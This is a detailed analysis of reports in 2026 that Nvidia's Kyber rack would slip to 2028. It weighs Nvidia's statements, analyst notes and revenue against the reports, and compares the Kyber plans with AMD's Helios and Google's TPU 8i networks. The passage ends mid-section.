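The Next Web reported that Nvidia at first had no comment on the SemiAnalysis thread. On Monday 6 July, a spokesperson told Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware only that "our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware asked follow-up questions but got no further details. It couldn't tell whether Nvidia meant the roadmap it had announced or a version it had since changed.

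The spokesperson mentioned neither Kyber nor a year, but some coverage soon presented the reply as a denial. The headline of Tu's 7 July article for DIGITIMES ended "Nvidia denies rumor", and on 10 July Li wrote that Nvidia had denied reports of a Kyber delay to 2028. Zhitong Finance's *"The roadmap is intact!" NVIDIA quickly refutes rumors of delays* (2026) went further in its title. Shilov wrote, more accurately, that the reply neither confirms nor denies the report.

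A reply that general is hard to interpret because Nvidia had made separate promises about its GPUs and its racks:

- Vera Rubin ships in 2026.
- Rubin Ultra GPUs ship in 2027.
- Kyber racks ship in 2027.

In its thread, SemiAnalysis reported a delay to a later year only for Kyber. Rubin Ultra also fits in Oberon racks, so Nvidia could keep both promises about GPUs and still not deliver Kyber until 2028.

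### What counts as the roadmap?

A roadmap can list products in order with or without dates. In 2025, Nvidia set a 2027 date for Kyber, but its March 2026 roadmap gave a date only for Vera Rubin. If the spokesperson meant the March 2026 version, Nvidia could ship Kyber in 2028 and still be following it. Kyber would also stay on the roadmap as the rack for Feynman, even if Nvidia never used it for Rubin Ultra.

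If Nvidia had already dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra, as SemiAnalysis and others reported, the spokesperson can't have meant that every detail announced in March still held. By calling the roadmap intact, the spokesperson probably meant that product names and approximate dates hadn't changed. As early as late May, Morgan Stanley expected a two-die package, according to Longport's *NVIDIA Computex Preview*, which called the four-die version a rumour even though Nvidia had announced it on stage.

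### The investor meetings in California

In the same week, Morgan Stanley hosted meetings in California between Nvidia and institutional investors. Huang attended with Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, and its head of investor relations, Toshiya Hari. Joseph Moore, who covers Nvidia for Morgan Stanley, then wrote a note about the meetings. Two Chinese outlets summarised it, Wallstreetcn on 12 July and IT之家 on 13 July.

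Both summaries say that Huang rejected talk of Rubin Ultra slipping to 2028, that the GPU would still ship in 2027, and that Nvidia is replacing the Kyber rack design. Wallstreetcn quotes Moore's description of the replacement as a "better solution" (更好的方案) and adds that it may allow a larger domain. Moore also wrote that 800-volt power and optical links between racks were on schedule.

Huang denied that the GPU was delayed, but SemiAnalysis's thread had reported a delay only to the rack. His answer would have reassured an investor who had heard only that "Rubin Ultra is delayed," but an investor who had asked about the 144-GPU rack would have learned that Nvidia was abandoning the existing design.

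Nvidia's words reached the public through an analyst, a Chinese reporter and, for English readers, a translation. The two summaries differ slightly. Wallstreetcn writes that the new design may support a larger computing domain (计算域), and IT之家 writes that it is meant to support larger computing clusters (算力集群). The difference between "domain" and "clusters" matters because a larger cluster doesn't require a new rack design, so Wallstreetcn's wording fits a discussion of racks better.

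The remark about Kyber is fairly credible, even though it was reported indirectly. Moore called Nvidia the top pick among chip stocks, and Morgan Stanley had organised the meetings, so Moore had little reason to invent a change that partly supports SemiAnalysis. Two outlets reported the remark, but both relied on the same note. The exact wording is less reliable. US securities rules restrict what a company may tell selected investors before telling the public, so Huang had a reason to stay vague about a rack Nvidia hadn't announced.

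IT之家 describes the new rack as an improvement to the system's architecture, not a change to the product roadmap. It isn't clear whether Huang, Moore or the reporter drew that distinction. If Huang did, it helps explain the 6 July statement. "Roadmap" would then cover GPUs but not racks, so Nvidia could replace Kyber entirely and still say its roadmap was intact.

### What might replace Kyber?

Neither summary gives a date or GPU count for the new rack. "Larger" presumably means more than Kyber's 144 GPUs, which is the most a single layer of its switches can connect, so Nvidia couldn't exceed that number just by fixing the midplane.

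NVL576 would fit Moore's description because it has a larger domain, depends on the optical links that Moore said were on schedule, and needs no Kyber midplane. But Nvidia had already announced NVL576 in March as an addition to Kyber, so it would be odd to call it a new design. A redesigned rack that replaces some of the copper with optical links would also fit. Both possibilities are guesses, because the summaries don't connect the remark about optics to the replacement.

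Nvidia would have little time to develop a completely new rack, since Moore's note came less than 18 months before the end of 2027. Nvidia showed its first Kyber prototype in March 2025 and was reportedly still choosing materials for the midplane about 15 months later. A new design could be ready in time if Nvidia had started work well before July, or if it reused most of Oberon. Otherwise, replacing Kyber would probably delay the larger domain until 2028, the year SemiAnalysis gave.

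Moore's note conflicts more directly with SemiAnalysis's forecast on power and optics. SemiAnalysis predicted in June that both technologies would reach large volumes late, while Nvidia apparently told investors that they were on schedule. The schedule isn't specified in the summaries, though, and Nvidia could be on time with a few early systems even if SemiAnalysis was right that mass production would be late.

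### Huang in Tokyo

Huang was in Tokyo on Wednesday 15 July to discuss AI and robotics in Japan. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* that, at a developer event there, he rejected reports of manufacturing problems with Nvidia's next systems. Shilov, citing Bloomberg, quotes him telling reporters that the reports were "not true" and that "Vera Rubin is already in production. Giant amounts of production incoming."

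Bloomberg presented Huang's statement that Vera Rubin would be delivered on schedule as an answer to SemiAnalysis. 杨, relaying Bloomberg's account in Chinese in *黄仁勋回怼SemiAnalysis的产品延期论，称英伟达Vera Rubin将按计划向客户交付*, explains that SemiAnalysis had blamed a delay on a specialised circuit board. The Miami Herald, also citing Bloomberg, wrote that Huang was rejecting reports of trouble with that board. But the board was Kyber's midplane, which isn't part of the Vera Rubin rack Huang was talking about. Shilov acknowledged that nobody may have asked Huang about Kyber.

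The accounts don't print the question Huang was answering when he said "not true," so it is unclear how much he denied. If a reporter asked about the circuit board, he was denying that the midplane was causing trouble, and this was the strongest answer Nvidia gave all month. If the question was about delays to Vera Rubin, which is how Shilov fills in the quotation, he said nothing about Kyber.

The names may have added to the confusion. Zhitong Finance calls the 2027 system "Vera Rubin Ultra", so a reporter asking about "Vera Rubin" might have meant either generation. Huang's answer can only describe the 2026 system, since Rubin Ultra was not in production in July 2026. 杨 notes that Huang gave no timetable.

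### Vera Rubin was already arriving

Huang was repeating an earlier message about Vera Rubin. In January, Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reported him saying that the chips were in production and would reach customers in the second half of the year. At that point, "in production" meant that all six chips in the platform had come back from Nvidia's manufacturing partners. On 31 May, Nvidia announced that the platform was "ramping into full production".

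The phrase covers everything from the first working chips to factories full of racks, so buyers can learn little from it about volume. They can learn more from deliveries. On 21 July, Nvidia wrote on its blog that the cloud company CoreWeave had been the first to get a Vera Rubin NVL72 running and validated. CoreWeave had used the rack to run DeepSeek-R1, producing ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. Google Cloud had a system running for the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence. A few days later, Nvidia added that Nebius had received its first rack at a site in Finland.

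These were early machines, and Nvidia still described Vera Rubin as ramping up. The 2026 generation had thus reached customers within weeks of the Kyber story, but that isn't evidence about Kyber, because Vera Rubin uses Oberon racks. The July blog entries don't mention Kyber or Rubin Ultra.

| What Nvidia said in July 2026 | Vera Rubin ships in 2026 | Rubin Ultra GPUs ship in 2027 | Kyber racks ship in 2027 |
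|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July, spokesperson: "Our roadmap is intact" | implied | implied | left open |
| Week of 6 July, investor meetings, via Moore | not in the summaries | affirmed | existing design to be replaced, no date for the new one |
| 15 July, Huang in Tokyo | production affirmed, no timetable given | left open | left open, unless "not true" referred to the circuit board |
| 21 July onwards, blog entries | affirmed, with racks running at customers | left open | left open |

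Nvidia became more specific over the month, but only about Vera Rubin. It did not promise Kyber in 2027 in any of the statements in the table.

### How Nvidia answered earlier reports

Some observers dismissed the Kyber story because they had heard similar ones before. Zhitong Finance quotes Jordan Klein, an analyst on Mizuho's trading desk, who said that reports of manufacturing delays at Nvidia appear constantly and called this one "pure noise". Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that Nvidia had faced and solved such challenges before. Unlike Klein's comment, Triolo's allows for a real delay, and the best-known earlier case supports his view.

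In August 2024, the news site The Information reported problems with Blackwell, then Nvidia's next generation. *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge* (Wu and King, 2024) cited people familiar with the matter, who said that Nvidia was reworking a version of Blackwell meant for data centres built around the previous generation. They also said that a product combining a CPU with a GPU would take longer than hoped to reach large volumes. Nvidia declined to comment on "rumors" and said that Blackwell "production is on track to ramp in the second half". Huang had already said in May that Blackwell was in full production.

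About three weeks later, with its results on 28 August, Nvidia acknowledged a problem. It said it had changed the Blackwell mask, the patterned plate used to print the chip, to improve yields. It expected production to begin ramping up in its fourth financial quarter, which started on 28 October. That October, Huang said a design flaw had lowered the yield and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault".

Nvidia's August statement was still correct, because nine weeks of the fiscal fourth quarter fell within 2024, and a ramp that began in those weeks began in the second half of the year. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter. The reports of trouble had also been correct. Nvidia had been asked about particular products and a manufacturing problem, and had answered about Blackwell as a whole.

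The Kyber statement has the same form as the 2024 one but commits Nvidia to less. In 2024 the company named the product and gave a six-month window that outsiders could check, while "Our roadmap is intact" includes no product or date.

Nvidia was much blunter in August 2025, when Fubon Research suggested that it was redesigning Rubin to compete with AMD's MI450 and that Rubin could be late. Nvidia told Barron's and Seeking Alpha that the claims were false and that Rubin was on schedule, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Denies Rubin Delay as AMD MI450 Spurs Redesign Speculation* (2025). JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur later relayed a similar message from an investor meeting with Toshiya Hari. All six designs were at TSMC and on track for the second half of 2026, according to TweakTown's *Analyst says all 6 of NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin AI chips*. The racks that customers had running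 in July 2026 support that schedule, but they don't confirm Nvidia's answer to Fubon's warning about limited volumes.

Nvidia was willing to name a product and call a report about it false when it was confident of the schedule. It didn't do that for Kyber on 6 July, when a reporter asked about that rack. This is weak evidence that the report was at least partly right. There are only two earlier cases, and a company may also avoid discussing a rack because it is still negotiating with suppliers or because customers would stop ordering the current one.

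### Which explanation fits best?

Moore's note is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis report being simply false. If the report was false, Kyber was still on course for 2027 with its midplane, and Huang's "not true" in Tokyo was a plain denial. But a company has little reason to replace a rack that is on schedule and can be manufactured, unless it has found something much better. Moore did describe a "better solution", so this is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence for Nvidia to give up a rack it had demonstrated four months earlier for a reason unrelated to the midplane, just as several sources were describing the midplane as difficult.

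It seems more likely that SemiAnalysis was right about Kyber and Nvidia was talking about its GPUs. Huang told investors that Rubin Ultra would ship in 2027, and in Tokyo he spoke about Vera Rubin. Neither remark conflicts with a late Kyber rack. The 6 July statement is also consistent with a delay if "roadmap" means the yearly sequence of GPUs.

Tom's Hardware suggested that Nvidia had already revised its roadmap, which fits that explanation. Reports before July of a two-die Rubin Ultra point to earlier changes, and Moore's note describes another. If so, SemiAnalysis may have been wrong to call Kyber delayed, since Nvidia was replacing it. The same decision could also be both a delay and a replacement. If Nvidia planned to put a new design into the 2028 racks and keep the Kyber name, suppliers would see their orders move by a year, while executives could tell investors about a better rack.

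Nvidia's promise to ship the Rubin Ultra GPU in 2027 is also somewhat uncertain. Longport reports that Rubin Ultra needs new masks in 2027 to work with HBM4E. According to TrendForce, the ordinary Rubin first reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in June 2025, and its racks were due to ship more than a year later. If Rubin Ultra's new masks weren't ready until 2027, the same interval would push it into 2028. It should need less time, because a two-die Rubin Ultra would share much of Rubin's design. Longport may also have meant the year in which production begins. But Nvidia could keep its promise by shipping only small volumes in December 2027.

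Nvidia's July statements also didn't address other parts of the thread, such as whether Nvidia had cancelled NVL72x2, whether cloud companies had objected to it, or how fast the two-die Rubin Ultra would be. For anyone planning a data centre, the largest omission was a date for a domain of more than 72 GPUs, which Nvidia could have given without discussing the midplane.

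## What has later evidence shown about Kyber's schedule?

Between August and early December 2026, Nvidia delivered Vera Rubin in large quantities and kept the Rubin Ultra GPU on its schedule for 2027. Neither fact shows when customers will get a Kyber rack, because both GPUs fit in the older Oberon rack.

### Did Vera Rubin ship in "giant amounts"?

Huang put no number on that July promise, so nobody can check it exactly. Revenue is the best available measure. In Nvidia's second-quarter results, published on 26 August, Huang described Vera Rubin as "now in full production". The platform brought in $20 billion in the third quarter, which ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter when Nvidia began ramping up its production. A Vera Rubin rack costs more than the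 first Blackwell racks did, so the number of racks probably grew less than revenue did.

The parts for one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack cost an estimated $7.8 million. If Nvidia received that much per rack, $20 billion would correspond to about 2,600 racks, or 185,000 GPUs. The true number could be well above or below that. Other companies make some of the parts, which would mean Nvidia received less per rack and sold more of them. But Nvidia also adds its own profit, and the $20 billion may include networking equipment sold alongside the racks, both of which would lower the count. Either way, the total was well beyond the handful of early machines that customers had running in July.

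Vera Rubin also seems to have added to Nvidia's older business instead of replacing it. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, up from $96.2 billion the quarter before. The increase of $19.6 billion almost equals Vera Rubin's $20 billion. If Vera Rubin had earned very little before August, revenue from everything else stayed at about $96 billion. Vera Rubin made up less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

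These figures also come from Nvidia, but they are stronger evidence than Huang's remarks because a listed company faces legal penalties for misreporting its revenue. However, they measure sales, and some of the hardware may not have been running yet. On that point, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell.

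### Why a fast ramp doesn't settle the Kyber question

The rack probably explains part of that speed, because cloud companies had already learned to install, cool and repair Oberon racks with Blackwell. They would have to learn much of this again for Kyber, which has upright blades, a midplane and an 800-volt power supply. So the month they needed for Vera Rubin is a poor guide to how long they would need for Kyber.

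The ramp does make the link chips less likely to delay Kyber. Vera Rubin's NVLink connections, which Nvidia has now sold in volume, use the same speed and two-way signalling as the March 2026 design for Kyber. But Vera Rubin has cables where Kyber has its midplane board, so its sales don't show whether that board works.

Nvidia had scheduled Kyber for the second half of 2027, so a customer who needed GPUs in the autumn of 2026 couldn't have bought a Kyber rack even on the original schedule. The $20 billion also isn't evidence, then, that customers had given up on Kyber and bought Oberon racks instead.

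### What Nvidia said about its roadmap in November

Nvidia announced its third-quarter results on 17 November, five days after announcing Huang's resignation. Harvey Jones, the chair of its board, linked the resignation to Huang's personal conduct, so it isn't evidence of trouble with a product. It does affect how much weight to give the company's reassurances, because Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and now also interim chief executive, had to convince investors that Nvidia could carry on without its founder.

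In the results announcement, Kress said that "our roadmap is on track", which is as vague as "our roadmap is intact" was in July. She had attended the July investor meetings where Huang reportedly said that Nvidia was replacing the Kyber design, so she presumably already knew about the change.

Kerravala is more specific, writing that the roadmap is set through "Vera Rubin Ultra next year and Feynman in 2028". This supports Huang's reported statement to investors in July that the Rubin Ultra GPU would still ship in 2027. In that sentence, though, Kerravala doesn't attribute the dates to Kress or anyone else, and names the GPU generations but not their racks.

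In March, Nvidia planned to put Feynman, due in 2028, in Kyber racks. If it still intends to, it needs a working Kyber or a replacement that year. SemiAnalysis's date for the delayed rack also falls in 2028, probably in the second half. A Kyber rack of Rubin Ultra GPUs might then go on sale only months before the same rack with newer GPUs, or alongside it. Some customers would skip the older version, and Nvidia might decide not to make it at all. In that case, Kyber would arrive on time for Feynman, but Nvidia would never release the 144-GPU version of Rubin Ultra.

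Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to roughly 75%, according to Kerravala. That year runs from February 2027 to January 2028, so it covers the whole period in which Kyber was due. But Kyber's first sales would be too small a part of the total to show, so the higher forecast doesn't mean the rack is on schedule.

Revenue for the second and third quarters of fiscal 2027 was $212 billion. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's fourth-quarter forecast was above analysts' expectations. If that quarter only matches the third, the three quarters will total about $328 billion. Growth of 75% on that amount gives about $574 billion, without counting the first quarter. If Kyber's launch were as large as Vera Rubin's $20 billion, it would account for less than 4% of the year's revenue.

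Nvidia's orders to its suppliers are no better a guide to Kyber's schedule. Shilov reports that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, and Kress said the supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. These commitments suggest that Nvidia expects strong demand for years. But most of the silicon and memory for Rubin Ultra could go into either rack, so Nvidia can make large commitments without knowing when Kyber will be ready.

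### Bank of America's estimate

Bank of America's estimate of $41.6 million for one Kyber NVL144 rack put Kyber back in the news in August. MPAK, writing for the Russian site iXBT, got the estimate and the bank's figures for the rack's memory from Wccftech.

| Memory | Amount | Estimated cost | Cost per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X, for the Vera CPUs | 216 terabytes | $2.8 million | about $13 |
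| HBM4E, for the Rubin Ultra GPUs | 124.4 terabytes | $2.5 million | about $20 |
| Total | 340.4 terabytes | $5.3 million | about $16 |

Memory makes up about 13% of the estimated price. The price of the whole rack is about $289,000 per GPU. Both amounts could change considerably before any rack ships. MPAK calls the memory costs very provisional because prices keep rising, and Shilov reported in November that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

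The CPU memory is another sign that the bank was working from an old design. The March 2026 version of Kyber has 72 CPUs, so the bank's figure of 216 terabytes would mean three terabytes for each, twice the maximum that Nvidia specifies for Vera. The figure fits the design announced in March 2025 much better. Nvidia said then that the rack would have 365 terabytes of fast memory. Its 144 four-die GPUs would account for 147 terabytes of that, leaving 218 for the CPUs, close to the bank's figure.

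None of this shows when Kyber will ship. Bank of America's estimate gave no shipping date, and an analyst can work out the cost of a rack from its list of parts without knowing when a factory will build it. The bank sells research to investors, who would want such figures to judge how much Kyber could be worth to Nvidia and to memory makers, even if the rack came a year late.

MPAK's article on the delay only repeats the July story, including the mistaken claim that the midplane connects eight Oberon racks. It says that Nvidia had postponed Kyber without cancelling it and that the rack's fate remained unclear. The article is another retelling of SemiAnalysis's report, so it adds no independent support.

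### The autumn conferences

Nvidia promoted Kyber and 800-volt power at the Open Compute Project's summit in October 2025. At the next summit, on 12 October 2026, it shared its Vera Rubin designs and, as Dotson reports, released version 1.2 of its MGX rack family. The new version includes standard parts for power, connections within the rack, and liquid-cooling pipes that join automatically when a worker slides in a tray.

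Sharing the Vera Rubin designs isn't evidence that Nvidia had changed its plans for Kyber. Nvidia gave the same organisation its Blackwell rack designs in 2024, when nobody was reporting a Kyber delay, and it had good reason to share the designs of the system it was then trying to ship. Meta's decision to use Nvidia's new Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch, announced at the same event, concerns the scale-out network and doesn't give Meta a larger scale-up domain.

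A month later, at the supercomputing conference SC26, Nvidia announced a GPU for scientific simulations called Rubin HPC. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a shipping date of 2028. The chip will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores (the general-purpose calculating units in Nvidia's GPUs), compared with just over 28,000 in the ordinary Rubin.

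*NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Rubin HPC will use NVLink 7, so the announcement may be relevant to Kyber. Vera Rubin uses the sixth generation of NVLink, and Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap paired the seventh with Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack. The announcement doesn't show that NVLink 7, and Kyber with it, has slipped to 2028, because Nvidia often uses one generation of NVLink in several products. Rubin Ultra could introduce NVLink 7 in 2027, and Rubin HPC could adopt it a year later. NVLink 7 could also reach customers in an Oberon rack.

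In November, SemiAnalysis compared Kyber with SpaceX's Kessel and reported that Kyber's midplane had 156 layers. If that number describes a new board, it could be the replacement design that Huang reportedly mentioned in July. Suppliers would then need time to test a board with many more layers, which would make the 2027 date harder to meet. But the figure may be the total for two 78-layer midplanes.

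Kessel is still in development, so it isn't yet evidence that such boards are practical. If SpaceX's suppliers can make its 84-layer board in quantity, it will be harder to argue that factories can't produce boards like these.

### When would a delay become visible?

Even if Kyber were on schedule, there would be little reason to expect finished racks by December 2026. Vera Rubin, whose first customer rack was running by 21 July 2026, gives an idea of how long before delivery the outward signs of progress appear. Making each of its milestones 17 months later gives a timetable for a Rubin Ultra system that reaches its first customer in December 2027, just before the year ends.

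| Milestone | Vera Rubin | Rubin Ultra system, at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finished GPU design goes to the factory | June 2025 | November 2026 |
| Nvidia announces that the chips are back | January 2026 | June 2027 |
| Nvidia announces a ramp into full production | end of May 2026 | end of October 2027 |
| First customer rack is running | July 2026 | December 2027 |
| End of the first large quarter of sales | October 2026 | March 2028 |

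A two-die Rubin Ultra might move faster than Vera Rubin did. Kyber could take longer, because Vera Rubin went into a rack that Nvidia already knew how to build. Even so, given Vera Rubin's timeline, a lack of Kyber news in late 2026 would mean little. Midplane production would have to start before rack production, so the first useful signs should come from the companies that make the midplane and its materials.

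Nvidia could plausibly still deliver the Kyber rack in 2027 if board makers start large-scale production of the midplane during the winter, as GF Securities expected. It would struggle to do so if they have to wait for the laminate that Ming-Chi Kuo expected in the second half of that year.

On this timetable, both dates for Kyber could also turn out to be defensible. If Nvidia delivered one rack to a favoured customer in December 2027, it could say it had shipped Kyber that year. At Vera Rubin's pace, large sales would follow in the first quarter of 2028, so most buyers would not get Kyber until 2028. For a company planning a data centre, the date of the first rack matters much less than when it can order a few hundred.

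## How do AMD's and Google's systems compare with Nvidia's 2027 options?

SemiAnalysis named AMD's MI500X and Google's "TPUv8i Broadfly" as two systems that could overtake Rubin Ultra in domain size. In December 2026 AMD was still shipping the generation before MI500, in a rack with a 72-GPU domain, the same size as Oberon's. Google had announced a domain of 1,024 chips, about seven times Kyber's 144. But each of those chips is much less powerful than a Rubin GPU, and data often has to pass through several of them to reach its destination.

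### AMD's Helios rack

AMD launched Helios, its first rack-scale system, on 23 July 2026, less than three weeks after the Kyber story. AMD's earlier GPUs worked in domains of eight. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) lists 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 CPUs per Helios rack, so each tray has four GPUs and one CPU.

Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026) gives each GPU 36 scale-up links of 400 gigabits per second:

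36 × 400 Gbit/s = 14.4 Tbit/s each way

A Vera Rubin GPU reaches the same speed with 72 links of 200 gigabits per second each. Both racks therefore offer 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions, or about 260 terabytes per second for the whole rack.

The wiring is similar too. Helios has six switch trays with two switches each, and every GPU has three links to each of the 12 switches, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. Data passes through one switch between any two GPUs, even two in the same tray. Nvidia needs 36 switches to do this because each of its switches has 144 ports of 200 gigabits, while each switch in Helios uses 432 lanes of that speed. The drawback of fewer, larger switches is that each GPU loses a sixth of its bandwidth when one switch tray is out of service, compared with a ninth in Vera Rubin.

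AMD's larger switches would also let it connect more GPUs. Each Helios link takes two lanes, so a switch can serve 216 links. If a rack had 36 of these switches and each GPU had one link to every switch, a single layer could connect 216 GPUs, compared with a maximum of 144 with Nvidia's switch. AMD could therefore exceed Kyber's GPU count without a better switch, though it would still have to run cables to all those GPUs.

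Helios links its GPUs with UALink, an open standard for connecting AI chips, carried over Ethernet hardware. Tom's Hardware (2026) warns that this may slow workloads that depend heavily on these links, but says versions with native UALink will also be available. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) notes that some of AMD's key networking figures come from simulations. Systems with equal bandwidth can still have different delays, and delay matters most when each GPU has only a few tokens to send.

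Helios has its clearest lead in memory. Each MI455X has 432 gigabytes, so the rack has 31 terabytes, about 50% more than Vera Rubin's 21. Rubin Ultra would bring an Oberon rack to 37 terabytes if its memory stacks are as large as Nvidia announced. But Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors*, relays a claim that low yields will force Nvidia to use stacks of 12 memory layers instead of 16. A two-die Rubin Ultra would then have 384 gigabytes, and the rack would have about 28 terabytes, less than Helios.

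Whether AMD's rack has more computing power than Nvidia's depends on which Nvidia figure is used. AMD (2026) rates Helios at 2.9 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) with 4-bit numbers and says that is 15% more than Vera Rubin. The comparison uses Nvidia's figure of 35 petaflops per GPU, or 2.5 exaflops per rack. But Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops per GPU, which it reaches by skipping zeros in the data. That would give its rack 3.6 exaflops, 24% more than Helios. Chu and colleagues write that many engineers doubt the extra speed will appear in practice.

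In October, AMD measured the MI455X at 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, and claimed up to 30% more throughput than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin. Peddie (2026) notes in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* that AMD ran the test itself and did not submit it to MLPerf, the benchmark it was based on. The test also measures total output, not how quickly each user gets a reply. Because it uses very large batches, it is a poor test of the links between GPUs.

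AMD has only recently begun shipping Helios. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors in early November that volume shipments of the MI455X had begun in the third quarter. According to 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*, the first racks were running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and Su expected many more in the fourth quarter. The volumes were small next to Nvidia's. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's whole data-centre business, including CPUs, brought in $8.5 billion in its third quarter. Vera Rubin alone brought Nvidia $20 billion in a quarter that ended about a month later.

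On 12 November AMD added a cheaper option, the MI450X, with the same links and 288 gigabytes of memory. Peddie found no price or availability date for it. The name can be confusing because Chu and colleagues, among others, had used "MI450X" earlier in the year for the main Helios GPU.

### What is known about MI500?

AMD has released few official details about Helios 500, the rack for its MI500 GPUs. Its July press release says the GPUs are coming in 2027 but gives no year for the rack. The same omission made Nvidia's statements about Rubin Ultra and Kyber hard to interpret. ServeTheHome says the rack will arrive "later next year", meaning 2027, and that AMD disclosed no significant specifications.

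AMD executives said MI500 would have a larger scale-up domain and use both copper and optical links, according to *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026). That commits AMD to more than 72 GPUs but not to a specific number.

AMD's MI500 Mega Pod would have 256 GPUs, according to a 2025 leak. Tom's Hardware described three linked racks, with 32 trays of four GPUs in each outer rack and 18 switch trays in the middle one. TweakTown's *AMD Instinct MI500 UAL256 Mega Pod should scale up to 256 GPUs* adds that each switch tray would have four switches of 102.4 terabits per second.

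These numbers fit together well. There would be 72 switches, so the bandwidth available to each GPU would be

72 × 102.4 / 256 = 28.8 Tbit/s each way

which is double that of Helios. A 102.4-terabit switch has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits, enough for two lanes to each of the 256 GPUs. Every GPU would still be only one switch away from every other. On paper, then, the leaked machine would beat Kyber both in the size of its domain and in the speed of each GPU's connection.

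The leak is still a poor basis for planning. TweakTown's article calls Helios "IF128", which would mean 128 GPUs if the number is used as it is in "UAL256", but AMD shipped Helios with 72. The article also calls the switch Vulcano, which is AMD's name for a network card. TweakTown attributes the 256 figure to SemiAnalysis, so it isn't independent support for what SemiAnalysis wrote about MI500X in July.

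AMD's schedule also leaves little room for delay. It launched Helios in July 2026, had the first racks running at customers by early November and expected larger volumes in the fourth quarter. On the same schedule, Helios 500 would reach a few customers in autumn 2027 and most in 2028. If it launched a few months later, nearly all deliveries would fall in 2028, the year SemiAnalysis gave for Kyber.

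### Google's TPU 8i and Boardfly

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is an AI chip that Google designs for its own data centres and rents out through its cloud. In April 2026 Google announced two versions of the eighth generation, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i mainly for running finished models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) calls the TPU 8i's network Boardfly, as does SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. The spelling "Broadfly" in 龙's quotation of the thread is a mistake. The name combines "board", for the boards in the design, with "dragonfly", an older type of supercomputer network.

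Google builds the network in three stages. Four chips share a board. Eight boards, all linked to one another by copper cable, make a group of 32 chips. Optical fibre then connects 36 groups into a pod of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at once.

The fibres run through optical circuit switches. An NVLink switch routes each piece of data separately, but an optical circuit switch holds a path of light open between two fixed ends until Google rearranges it. The TPUs therefore have to relay data for one another.

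Each board has 16 external connections and uses 11 of them inside its group. That leaves five for other groups, or 40 for a group of eight boards, which is enough for a direct link to each of the 35 other groups. The longest trip in the pod takes seven hops. One way to arrive at that number is:

1. across the first board, to the chip with a link to the right neighbouring board
2. to that board
3. across it, to the chip with the right optical link
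4. over fibre to the destination group
5. across the board where the data arrives
6. to the destination board
7. across that board to the final chip

This count assumes that all four chips on a board are directly linked to each other, as in Google's diagram. The accompanying text describes a ring, in which chips at opposite corners would be two hops apart, so the actual routes may differ.

Each TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as a Rubin GPU. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives its link bandwidth as 19.2 terabits (2.4 terabytes) per second, but Google doesn't say whether this figure counts one direction or both. A TPU 8i has two-thirds of the scale-up bandwidth of a Vera Rubin GPU or an MI455X if the figure counts both directions, and a third more than either if it counts only one.

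In other respects, the chip is much less powerful than Rubin. It performs 10.1 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, compared with Rubin's 35, and reads its memory at 8.6 terabytes per second, compared with 22. A pod of 1,024 chips has about as much computing power as 295 Rubin GPUs and as much memory bandwidth as 400. Tom's Hardware also concluded that, chip for chip, the new TPUs still trail Nvidia's and AMD's products.

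Google promised in April that both TPUs would be generally available "later this year", but it is unclear whether outside customers could rent a TPU 8i by early December. On 9 November Google announced two more TPUs in the family, the 8tx and the 8i Max (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The 8i Max puts two chips in one package for work with long contexts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Anyone comparing pods will soon have to check whether Google is counting chips or packages, as they already do with Nvidia's labels.

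### Why 1,024 TPUs are not like 1,024 GPUs in a rack

The older design for large TPU domains is the 3D torus, which Google still uses to connect 9,600 TPU 8t training chips. The chips form a three-dimensional grid in which each chip links to its six nearest neighbours and the two ends of every row are joined. The wiring is simple, and the design scales to thousands of chips because adding more never requires a bigger switch.

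The cost is distance. Gupta and Mugazambi work through the case of 1,024 chips in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16. Data can go either way round each loop, so the farthest chip is half a loop away in every direction:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

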